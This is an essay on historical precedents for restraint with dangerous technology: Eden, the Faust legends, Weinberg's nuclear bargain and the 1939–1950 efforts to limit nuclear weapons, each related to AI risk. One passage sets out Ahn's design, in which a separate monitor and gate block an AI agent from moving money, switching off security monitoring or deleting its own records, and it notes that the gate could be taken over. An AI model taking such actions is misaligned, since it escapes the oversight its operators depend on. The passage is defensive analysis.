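Immanuel Kant's 1786 essay "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" reinterprets the disobedience in Eden as the beginning of free choice. According to *Instinct, That Voice of God* (Tanaka, 2013), Kant takes the voice of God to be the instinct that guides animals to their food. He leaves out the serpent. Human beings, helped by imagination, discover that they can want something instinct doesn't lead them to, and they try it. Reason then gives them some control over sexual desire, lets them look ahead, and finally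 leads them to see themselves as the purpose of nature.

For Kant, then, leaving Eden is a step forward. It is hard on individuals, who now have to work and know they will die, but they can hope that their children will have better lives. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whose influence Tanaka traces in the essay, thought that looking ahead was the source of human misery and saw the same change as a decline.

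If Kant is right, refraining would have kept humans as contented animals. But his version replaces the warning with an instinct about diet, so it gives no reason to think it wise to ignore a threat of death from someone who knows what would happen. His consolation also depends on later generations benefiting, and there would be none if an AI catastrophe killed everyone.

Another tradition holds that the fall was fortunate because of what followed. The Exsultet, a hymn that Catholics sing at the Easter Vigil, calls Adam's sin a "happy fault" because it brought so great a redeemer. In John Milton's poem *Paradise Lost* (1667), Adam learns of the redemption to come and wonders whether he should repent or rejoice. But earlier in the poem, God says Adam would have been happier knowing only good. A fault can be fortunate only if someone later puts it right. A minor AI disaster might turn out for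 the best if it led to better safety rules, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Milton also adds a claim by the serpent that it ate the fruit and gained the power of speech, which gives Eve what looks like experimental evidence that the fruit is safe. Rivalry enters his version only after she eats, when she considers keeping the fruit from Adam to gain an advantage over him. She decides to share it, partly because she fears that she will die and that Adam will marry another Eve.

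### Eden in writing about AI

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) first uses Eden as a story about temptation. He thinks AI is more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to fight humanity on its own. AI would offer godlike knowledge and the wealth and power that come with it, and some very rich people might want their own minds to become the most powerful on the planet. Hibbard notes that Bill Joy and Bill McKibben had argued that humanity can and should forgo AI, but he expects the benefits will probably be too attractive to resist.

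He returns to the story when he explains why he wants AI. As a child he lay in bed wondering why anything exists, and he hopes AI will help him find out. He admits that this hope resembles Adam and Eve's wish for knowledge that belonged to God, and that the story may be a warning to give up the search. But he sides with Galileo, who didn't believe that the God who gave people reason intended them not to use it.

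Hibbard calls AI dangerous to humanity, wants developers to test it before they deploy it, and accepts that people who gave it up might still find meaning in their lives. But he doesn't want that future, which makes his book an unusually candid example of desire as a reason not to refrain. Galileo's remark supports Hibbard's curiosity better than it supports building AI at any particular time, because people can also use their reason to decide that they should wait.

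Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, puts the AI in Adam's position. Ahn finds in Genesis 2 a wide area of permitted activity, a specific limit, and a grave consequence for crossing it. An AI agent should similarly be free to work within limits people have set in advance. A business agent, for example, might be allowed to handle documents but not to send money to outside accounts without authorisation, turn off security monitoring or delete its own records.

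In Ahn's design, a separate monitor checks any action the agent tries to take outside its own system, and a gate allows it, holds it for review or blocks it. This way, safety doesn't rely on the agent to obey. The principle comes from the forbidden tree, but the mechanism is closer to the cherubim. Ahn presents Genesis as an analogy that requires no religious belief, and says the Bible doesn't prescribe an emergency shutdown.

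Ahn hasn't built or tested the system, and it would offer no guarantee if an attacker took over the gate. It would also restrain only the AI. A company could put all its agents behind such a gate and keep training more powerful ones, so the proposal leaves open whether the builders would hold back.

### How far the parallel holds

Restraint was in several ways easier in Eden than it is with AI. God, whom the couple had good reason to trust, forbade a single tree and announced the penalty in advance. Experts disagree about the danger of AI, some of the people who warn about it also sell it, and there is no obvious line between a safe model and one that is too powerful. Someone might conclude that if people couldn't refrain in Eden, they have no hope of doing so with AI.

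But AI developers also have advantages that Adam and Eve lacked. Developers can study a weaker model before they build a stronger one, while the couple could test the warning only by eating the fruit. God gave no reason for the rule, but people who call for restraint can give reasons and answer objections. If Augustine is right that the fruit was harmless in itself, the couple failed a test of obedience. The danger from AI wouldn't depend on anyone having forbidden it, so a company that believed the warnings could hold back out of self-interest.

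The guard at the end of the story is harder to reproduce for AI. God had power over everyone in the garden and did not need the fruit. No one has comparable authority over every AI developer, and the governments best able to control access to the hardware may want to build the most powerful AI themselves.

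## Faust: a bargain made knowingly, with the cost deferred

Eve ate the fruit partly because the serpent had told her she wouldn't die, but Faust knows what he will owe. In the legend, he is a German scholar who signs a contract promising his soul to the devil in return for years of magical help. People now call a technology a "Faustian bargain" if it brings large benefits at first and great harm later. Versions of the story differ on whether Faust could stop and on who suffers because he doesn't.

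### Twenty-four years

The real Faust seems to have been a travelling magician in the early 1500s. In 1587 the Frankfurt printer Johann Spies published a cheap, anonymous popular book about him. In it Faust signs a pact with the devil in his own blood, a spirit serves him for 24 years, and then the devil takes his soul. Within a few years the English playwright Christopher Marlowe turned the story into *Doctor Faustus*.

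Marlowe's Faustus gets plenty of warnings. Mephistopheles, the devil who answers his summons, says he is already in hell because he has lost heaven, and begs Faustus to stop making such demands. Faustus's blood congeals when he tries to sign, and after he signs, the Latin for "Man, flee" appears on his arm. He still tells Mephistopheles that he thinks hell is a fable. So disbelief plays a part even in this bargain, and more evidence wouldn't have changed his mind, since he could hardly have had better than a devil's own account of hell.

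The delay also makes damnation easier to accept. Suppose Faustus gives each year 5% less weight than the year before. The 24 years of magic then get 71% of the weight, and the eternity after them gets 29%. He would take the deal even if a year in hell were twice as bad as a year of magic is good. Many businesses discount future income at least this steeply, which may be sensible for money but not for damnation or extinction.

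Faustus also gets less than he hoped for. Before signing, he plans to surround Germany with a wall of brass and drive out a foreign prince. Afterwards he plays tricks on the Pope and fetches grapes in January for a pregnant duchess, but he still owes his soul. If people accept a risk from AI because it might cure most diseases, and companies then use it mainly to sell advertising, everyone will have run the same risk for a much smaller benefit.

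Faustus has chances to get out of his bargain. In the chapbook, a pious old neighbour almost persuades him to repent, but the devil threatens him and he signs a second contract. Marlowe keeps this episode and adds a good angel, who tells Faustus that it is never too late if he "can" repent (in the 1604 edition) or "will" repent (in the 1616 edition). Scholars still argue about whether Marlowe's Faustus is unable to turn back or merely unwilling. Either way, he often believes he is past saving, which removes his reason to try. The fatalism that Martin describes in the AI industry could work similarly. People who are sure that somebody will build superintelligence have little reason to find out whether they could prevent it.

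### Goethe's wager

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe worked on his version of *Faust* for about sixty years and published Part One in 1808. He changes the contract by having Mephistopheles offer to serve Faust in this world if Faust will serve him in the next. Faust replies that the next world hardly concerns him. He has studied philosophy, medicine, law and theology without feeling any wiser, and he has just cursed hope, faith and, above all, patience.

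Goethe's Faust doubts that the devil has anything worth buying. *Happiness as a Faustian bargain* contrasts his strange demands with the predictable ones of earlier Fausts, who want pleasure, power and knowledge. He asks for food that doesn't satisfy, gold that runs through the fingers, and fruit that rots before anyone can pick it. He is sure that nothing will content him, so he offers a bet. If he ever lies down at ease, or asks a passing moment to "linger awhile", his life can end and the devil can have him. Mephistopheles advises him to think again before it's too late.

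Goethe's version reverses the role of stopping. Marlowe's Faustus could save himself by giving up magic and repenting. Goethe's Faust is safe only as long as he is dissatisfied, so he must follow every success with another project. Similarly, a gambler who had agreed to forfeit everything on leaving the table would keep playing even when he was ahead, and even if nobody else was playing.

Faust loses his wager by being content, so he could abandon a project he disliked without losing. An AI company can be in a similar position. If investors have paid for a share in models that don't exist yet, the company can drop a failed line of research without alarming them, but it can't easily announce that its present model is good enough and that it will stop there. Unlike Faust, its managers could renegotiate, or a law could release them from the bet by stopping their competitors too.

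In this version, Faust wants to feel everything that human beings can feel. He doesn't sell his soul for knowledge, which he says he now loathes. Other people suffer the consequences. He seduces a young woman, Gretchen, whose mother dies from a sleeping potion he supplied, and he kills her brother in a fight. Part One ends with Gretchen in prison, awaiting execution for drowning their baby, while Faust escapes with Mephistopheles.

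### The land by the sea

Goethe finished Part Two shortly before he died in 1832. By its last act, Faust is very old and has found a project that might satisfy him. In *That Shine of Heavenly Light*, Ross writes that the Emperor, whom Faust has served in part by introducing paper money, grants him the right to reclaim land from the sea. Faust's workers build dykes, and gardens and villages replace the water. An old man, Philemon, admires the result, but his wife, Baucis, remembers cries of anguish in the night and says that human beings bled for the work.

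The couple live in a hut on the high ground beside the new land, next to a chapel and some linden trees. Faust offers them a new home on his reclaimed land, but they don't trust it and refuse to move. He wants to build a platform in the trees to look over everything he has achieved. The spot is tiny compared with what he already owns, but he says not having it spoils the rest. He orders Mephistopheles to move them out.

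Mephistopheles arrives with three thugs. The old couple die of fright, a traveller staying with them dies fighting, and the hut burns down with the bodies inside. Faust is appalled and protests that he meant an exchange, not a robbery. But he knew whom he was sending, and because he made the decision and left the method to someone else, he can keep the land while condemning the crime.

That night a spirit called Care blinds Faust. He hurries his workers on, telling Mephistopheles to find more of them by pay, persuasion or force, and delights in the sound of their spades. But the diggers are lemures, spirits of the dead, and they are digging his grave. Mephistopheles has already remarked aside that the sea will take back everything Faust has built. Faust imagines millions of free people living on the new land, in constant danger from the water and better for it. He says he might say to such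 a moment, "Abide, you are so fair!" He enjoys it in anticipation and falls dead.

Mephistopheles assumes he has won the bet. But Faust has said only what he might say to a moment that hasn't come, so it is hard to tell who won, and nobody decides. Angels scatter roses, distract Mephistopheles and carry off Faust's soul, singing that they can save anyone who keeps striving. Gretchen, now among the penitents in heaven, pleads for him.

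### Does Goethe excuse him?

Ross reads the play as a warning against grand projects in which the end justifies the means. Faust uses people as tools, and his subjects are slaves however pleasant their gardens. Ross compares the dyke to Stalin's canals and irrigation schemes, and quotes Goethe's maxim that unconditional activity of any kind ends in bankruptcy. But Goethe didn't dislike all large projects. Ross also reports that Goethe was interested in the Panama and Suez canals and hoped to see a canal join the Danube to the Rhine.

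The best-known defence of Faust's ambition is in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* (1982), by the American political theorist Marshall Berman. He describes Faust as a dreamer, then a lover, and finally a developer, whose own growth depends on transforming the physical and social world. Anderson, in *Modernity and Revolution*, sums up this reading as a "tragedy of the developer", in which Faust frees himself by holding back the sea. The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book notes that Berman sees the human costs of development, including Faust's own obsolescence, but still admires him.

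Berman takes Philemon and Baucis seriously, as early examples of the many people in modern history who have been in the way of progress. He thinks development can free people, and distinguishes it from "pseudo-Faustian" projects such as Stalin's White Sea canal, which killed thousands of labourers and was of little use. So he and Ross disagree mainly about whether crimes like the murders are part of development itself, and less about whether the murders are wrong. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that much of the play has nothing to do with development, and that Berman discards the first three acts of Part Two to make his thesis fit.

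Even in Act V, the murders are a poor example of a necessary sacrifice. The dyke already stands, and Faust could have had his view from somewhere else or waited a few years for two very old people to die. Someone can think the land was worth reclaiming and still condemn him for the murders. The labourers who died building the dyke are a harder case, because the land might not have been reclaimed without them.

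Faust's salvation doesn't settle the matter either. The angels' song also mentions love from above, and in 1831 Goethe told his friend Johann Peter Eckermann that Faust needed both this love and his own ever purer activity to be saved. It is hard to see much purity in his last days. Even if striving earns him mercy, it doesn't bring back Philemon and Baucis, and engineers can't rely on divine mercy when they plan for safety.

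### Can a culture be unable to stop?

In the twentieth century, some writers applied Faust to whole societies. The German writer Oswald Spengler called Western culture "Faustian". In *Man and Technics* (1931), he traces its restlessness back to medieval monks who dreamed of perpetual motion. He says they wanted to build a world of their own and so become God. In his account, each discovery makes further discoveries both possible and necessary, and each satisfied wish produces a thousand new ones. Inventors want the triumph of solving a problem and don't care whether the result is useful or dangerous. Spengler thinks it naive to imagine that any of them ever suppressed a discovery out of concern for its effects, and sees "no wise renunciation to be made".

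Spengler does think the machines will stop eventually. He says the most gifted young people are already turning from engineering to sport, the occult and a simpler life, and that Western technology will end with the culture that made it. This would be exhaustion rather than restraint, because nobody would have weighed the danger and decided to stop. He also ties his theory to the supposed qualities of "Nordic" peoples, and predicts that other peoples will use machines only as weapons against the West and then discard them. Nothing supports the racial claim, and a century of invention in Japan counts against the prediction.

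The deeper problem is that a Faustian character can't explain why the United States built nuclear weapons but gave up biological ones, since it had that character throughout. Spengler might call giving up a weapon a sign of weariness, but the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the year it landed men on the Moon, so weariness with technology is an unlikely explanation. If building a technology shows the Faustian spirit and giving one up shows that spirit's decline, no decision could count against the theory.

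Spengler is more convincing about individuals. Some inventors do care more about solving a problem than about the consequences. According to an essay in the newsletter Falltide, this is true of AI entrepreneurs who carry on while saying their work might cause human extinction, and they can't stop because they live for the moment when the machine works. But the essay also describes innovation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which anyone who stops falls behind.

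If every rival stopped, a builder driven by the race would be glad to stop too, while one driven by the thrill would continue. Hassabis and Amodei have expressed support for a joint pause, which fits the race explanation better. But expressing support required nothing of them, and both motives could be at work.

### Weinberg's bargain

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where he helped develop nuclear reactors. He first called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain in 1971 and published the argument in the journal *Science* in 1972. In a passage quoted by the blog Nuclear Green (2010), he says that "we nuclear people" offer society an almost inexhaustible source of energy. In return, society must provide "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it isn't used to. The comparison casts society as Faust and the scientists as Mephistopheles, which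 is odd because Weinberg thought society should accept the bargain.

Weinberg still thought so in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. By then, he admits in *Nuclear Energy*, scholars had told him that Goethe's Faust doesn't really make a bargain. He answered that his meaning was clear, and pointed out that Faust is saved. He took the angels' promise to those who keep striving as a reason to hope that people would master this "complex and unforgiving technology".

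The best estimate before the accident was that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a meltdown that released a significant amount of radioactivity. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident every 200 years on average, and 10,000 would have one every two years, which Weinberg thought the public would never tolerate. Wider use could therefore make the technology unacceptable unless each reactor became safer as more were built.

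Weinberg wanted to group reactors on about a hundred permanent, isolated sites. He also wanted better designs, tighter security and a professional corps of operators. In 1979 a nuclear plant superintendent earned about $40,000 a year and the pilot of a transatlantic jet earned $100,000, and Weinberg thought the superintendent's pay should reflect the responsibility. His case for the bargain depended on how bad the alternatives were. He was happy for solar power to take over if it could do the job, but he doubted that it could, and he was already worried about carbon dioxide from coal.

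The terms of a bargain like this can also change. Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg's own laboratory developed, could have avoided much of the danger and destroyed the longest-lived waste. A less dangerous AI design may likewise offer many of the benefits, so people should consider the alternatives before deciding that the benefits justify the risk.

The economist Allen Kneese rejected the bargain, at least for the time being. *The Faustian Bargain*, his 1973 statement to the US Atomic Energy Commission, argues that even a few decades of nuclear power would leave waste for people to guard for some 200,000 years. Weinberg thought 1,000 years would be enough, because the waste would then be no more dangerous than the original uranium. Kneese proposed phasing out the existing reactors, cleaning up fossil fuels and working on other sources of energy. Research on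 fission could continue, so that society could return to it if everything else failed.

Some people compared guarding nuclear waste to maintaining the dykes of Holland, and Goethe's Faust also builds dykes to hold back the sea. Kneese thought the comparison was a bad one. He wrote that when the sea broke through in the 1950s, it destroyed property but killed nobody. He was wrong about the deaths, since the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. His larger point still holds, because the Dutch could repair their dykes, but the waste would need guarding long after the last reactor had closed.

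### Who signs and who pays

The parallel with AI is closest when a developer says its product might be disastrous and builds it anyway. The rewards also come first, since a company can sell a useful model long before anyone knows whether its successors will stay under control. But Marlowe's Faustus is certain to lose his soul on a fixed date, whereas an AI developer risks a disaster that may never happen. Goethe's Faust is more like the developer, because he makes a wager he expects to win. It is easier to see how a sensible person could agree to a bargain on those terms, and they would also be harder to talk out of it.

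Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, finds a different warning in Goethe in *You Are Equal To The Spirit You Understand*. Early in Part One, Faust summons the Earth Spirit and claims to be its equal, and the spirit answers that he is equal only to the spirit he understands. Gardels takes this as advice to people who know a lot about a little. His example is Craig Venter, a genome-sequencing pioneer who once expected that scientists would soon control biological design. In 2023 Venter said that the more researchers learned, the more they realised they didn't know.

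Gardels also reports an objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks stories like *Faust* comfort people by suggesting that any attempt to make something better than a human being will fail. Harari finds it more frightening that the attempt might succeed. This is a fair criticism of reading Faust as assurance that natural limits will stop us. It doesn't weaken the case for restraint, since people who fear losing control of superintelligence do so because they think someone could build it.

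The parallel fails on consent. Marlowe's Faustus signs away only his own soul, but the risks of AI fall mostly on people who never agreed to them. Falltide cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers that put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees accepts a risk of that size. The expected loss is 250 lives among its employees and about 400 million among everyone else. The employees may be brave to accept the risk to themselves, but that gives them no right to accept it for other people.

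Goethe's version comes closer because Gretchen, Philemon and Baucis suffer for what Faust wants. The old couple even had the chance to refuse, but it didn't help them. Kneese wanted Congress to vote openly on nuclear power. Physicists and economists could supply information, he said, but only an elected legislature could legitimately decide to impose such a danger. A similar vote on AI would give Americans a say, but it would leave out the other 96% of the people at risk and everyone not yet born.

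## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1950: restraint proposed and refused

On four occasions between 1939 and 1950, some of the people who built nuclear weapons tried to hold back or proposed that everyone should, and each time the work went on. Restraint depended on more than one person's refusal, since those involved had colleagues, rivals and a war to consider.

### Szilard's secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process now called fission. If each fission releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it starts a chain reaction that might be used to generate power or destroy a city. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain it. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists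 share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's proposal for secrecy. They found secrecy alien to science, and they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard expected many people to think it was too early to act until it was too late.

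When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was studying fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He remarked that every nuclear laboratory was probably working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its discovery that fission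 releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

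On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date to protect credit for discoveries but delay printing. The manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan would work but went along with it, and the French still had to agree.

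Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. When Szilard asked again, Joliot answered that they should publish. On 7 April the group sent *Nature* its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to an American letter that had already appeared in print. Weart, who had the participants' papers and recollections, finds several other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and expected nuclear power much sooner. The group would need money to develop nuclear power, and getting it might depend on publishing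 first. They also thought copies of the secret papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia laboratory.

Disbelief, private gain and distrust all played a part, and nobody can say which was decisive. The distrust would have been the easiest to overcome. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. In the only letter they had from Fermi, he told them they were in a race.

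The April paper soon prompted action in Britain and Germany. A British physicist who read it decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes.

### How secrecy took hold

Szilard's cables had failed to stop physicists from publishing on fission, but the outbreak of war in September 1939 led those in Britain, France and Germany to stop. Physicists in neutral countries, including the United States, mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors and persuaded a few others to do the same. He asked the US government to impose secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

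A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep this result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him too. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

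In June 1940 two physicists in California published a first step towards making plutonium, not realising that it could fuel a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, had recently put Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, in charge of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. The subcommittee would release the harmless papers and pass the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers, and their authors would get credit later. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission, although no law backed it. As the German army was completing its defeat of France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

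Breit's plan was much like the one Joliot had rejected, but it needed the consent only of American editors and scientists, who were now frightened. It also restrained only publication. Szilard had no wish to stop work on the bomb in America, and in 1939 he had helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The secrecy was also imperfect, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

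### A race with one runner

The American bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project, began in earnest in late 1941. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since fission was a German discovery and German physicists had started work in 1939. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the research small.

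The Allies were slow to learn this. Makhijani cites an official American report of August 1943, which suggested that if the war went on "unduly" long, Germany might have a usable bomb before the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, FAS (1994), reports that British scientists knew better by that summer but seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did hear. In November 1944 an American intelligence team searching a laboratory in Strasbourg found papers showing that the Germans hadn't even built a working reactor.

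In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat explains why he left Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. He was a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, and he worked on the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

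Rotblat wrote his account some forty years later and admits he may not have Groves's exact words. But Groves told a hearing in 1954 that he had considered Russia the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge, which makes the story easy to believe.

The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Others had refused to join, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists had a conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let others decide how to use their work.

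This is one man's impression of his colleagues, but some of them confirmed parts of it. The physicist Richard Feynman said late in life that he had joined because of the danger from Germany and never thought to reconsider when Germany was defeated. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people and was close to success. Fear of Germany had started it, but curiosity, ambition and the war with Japan were enough to keep it going.

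Rotblat's departure also had little chance of influencing others, because he couldn't tell them why he was leaving. Security officers showed his superior, James Chadwick, a file accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Makhijani interviewed project veterans who didn't recall scientists discussing the bomb's targets until well into 1945. When Szilard and others organised that summer, they mainly opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, since there was no longer much point in opposing its construction.

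### A plan to own the world's uranium

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments took up the question of restraint. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, to prepare a plan. Acheson appointed a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The panel's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

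The panel started from the fact that most of the steps needed to make nuclear fuel are also needed to make a bomb. If countries ran their own plants and promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage and guess what each government intended. The panel thought this would require a very large number of inspectors and create suspicion.

It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that mined its own uranium would be breaking the rules, so nobody would need to prove that it intended to build a bomb. Countries could still run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel treated to be useless for bombs. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have far more than the others if the system collapsed. The panel estimated that a government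 seizing the plants on its territory would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs, which would give other countries time to respond.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that fuel can't be treated to make it useless for bombs in the way the panel believed. Prospectors also later found uranium in many places where the panel hadn't expected it. Even if every government had accepted the plan, it would have needed substantial revision.

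President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He let private companies keep a role in mining, and he wanted swift penalties for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says the report had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with another plan.

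| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up in a later stage, once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the ban taking effect |
| **Dangerous plants** | Owned or managed by the Authority | Left in national hands |
| **Checking** | Inspectors with free access | A committee to work out methods later |
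| **Punishment** | By the Security Council, without a veto | By each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and its plants while the United States still had bombs and was free to make more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were America's ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to give up both at the start. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to detect cheating. Truman told Baruch that America shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

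The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the violator vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the public that denying violators a veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

On the last day of 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council a report based on the Baruch Plan. Ten of the Commission's members had voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, so it went no further. Talks continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

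### Could any plan have worked?

Some historians put the failure down to Stalin. David Holloway examines Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Holloway thinks Stalin mainly wanted to deny the Americans a political advantage while sounding reasonable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin wouldn't have given up his own bomb.

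Others stress American reluctance. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The bomb seemed a cheap substitute for the huge army that America was sending home. Officials also expected their monopoly to last, which gave them much less reason to bargain. Groves guessed that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two of the government's senior scientists had guessed three or four years, and the Soviets took four.

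A third explanation would apply even to leaders who wanted a deal. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where in the Soviet Union to aim their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring system could have satisfied Washington without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They think the negotiations would have failed even without some of these causes, so better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved them.

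This seems right, but it leaves open what kind of failure it was. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin would have built the bomb even after America disarmed, reassurance would have been useless. If he built it because he was sure America wouldn't disarm, the two countries may have been in something closer to a stag hunt. Neither government took a large enough risk to test which was true.

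### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 came sooner than most American officials expected and revived interest in the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. According to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present advised against it. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but couldn't conclude that the country should hold back.

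The committee gave moral, military and technical reasons against building the hydrogen bomb. *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) explained that once engineers could ignite the bomb, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. Few military targets were large enough to need it, so its main use would be to kill civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the danger to mankind "wholly" outweighed any military advantage. They thought America could set an example of limits on war by refusing to build it.

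Fermi and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, used stronger language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But their opposition depended partly on other countries. They wanted the United States to invite the world to join a pledge not to develop the bomb, and they thought America could detect a violation because a country would have to test it.

There were also serious technical doubts. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but nobody had a design that clearly worked. The Super might also need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and reactors making tritium would produce less plutonium for atomic bombs. The committee recommended making more atomic bombs instead, including smaller ones for the battlefield, and argued that these would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built a Super.

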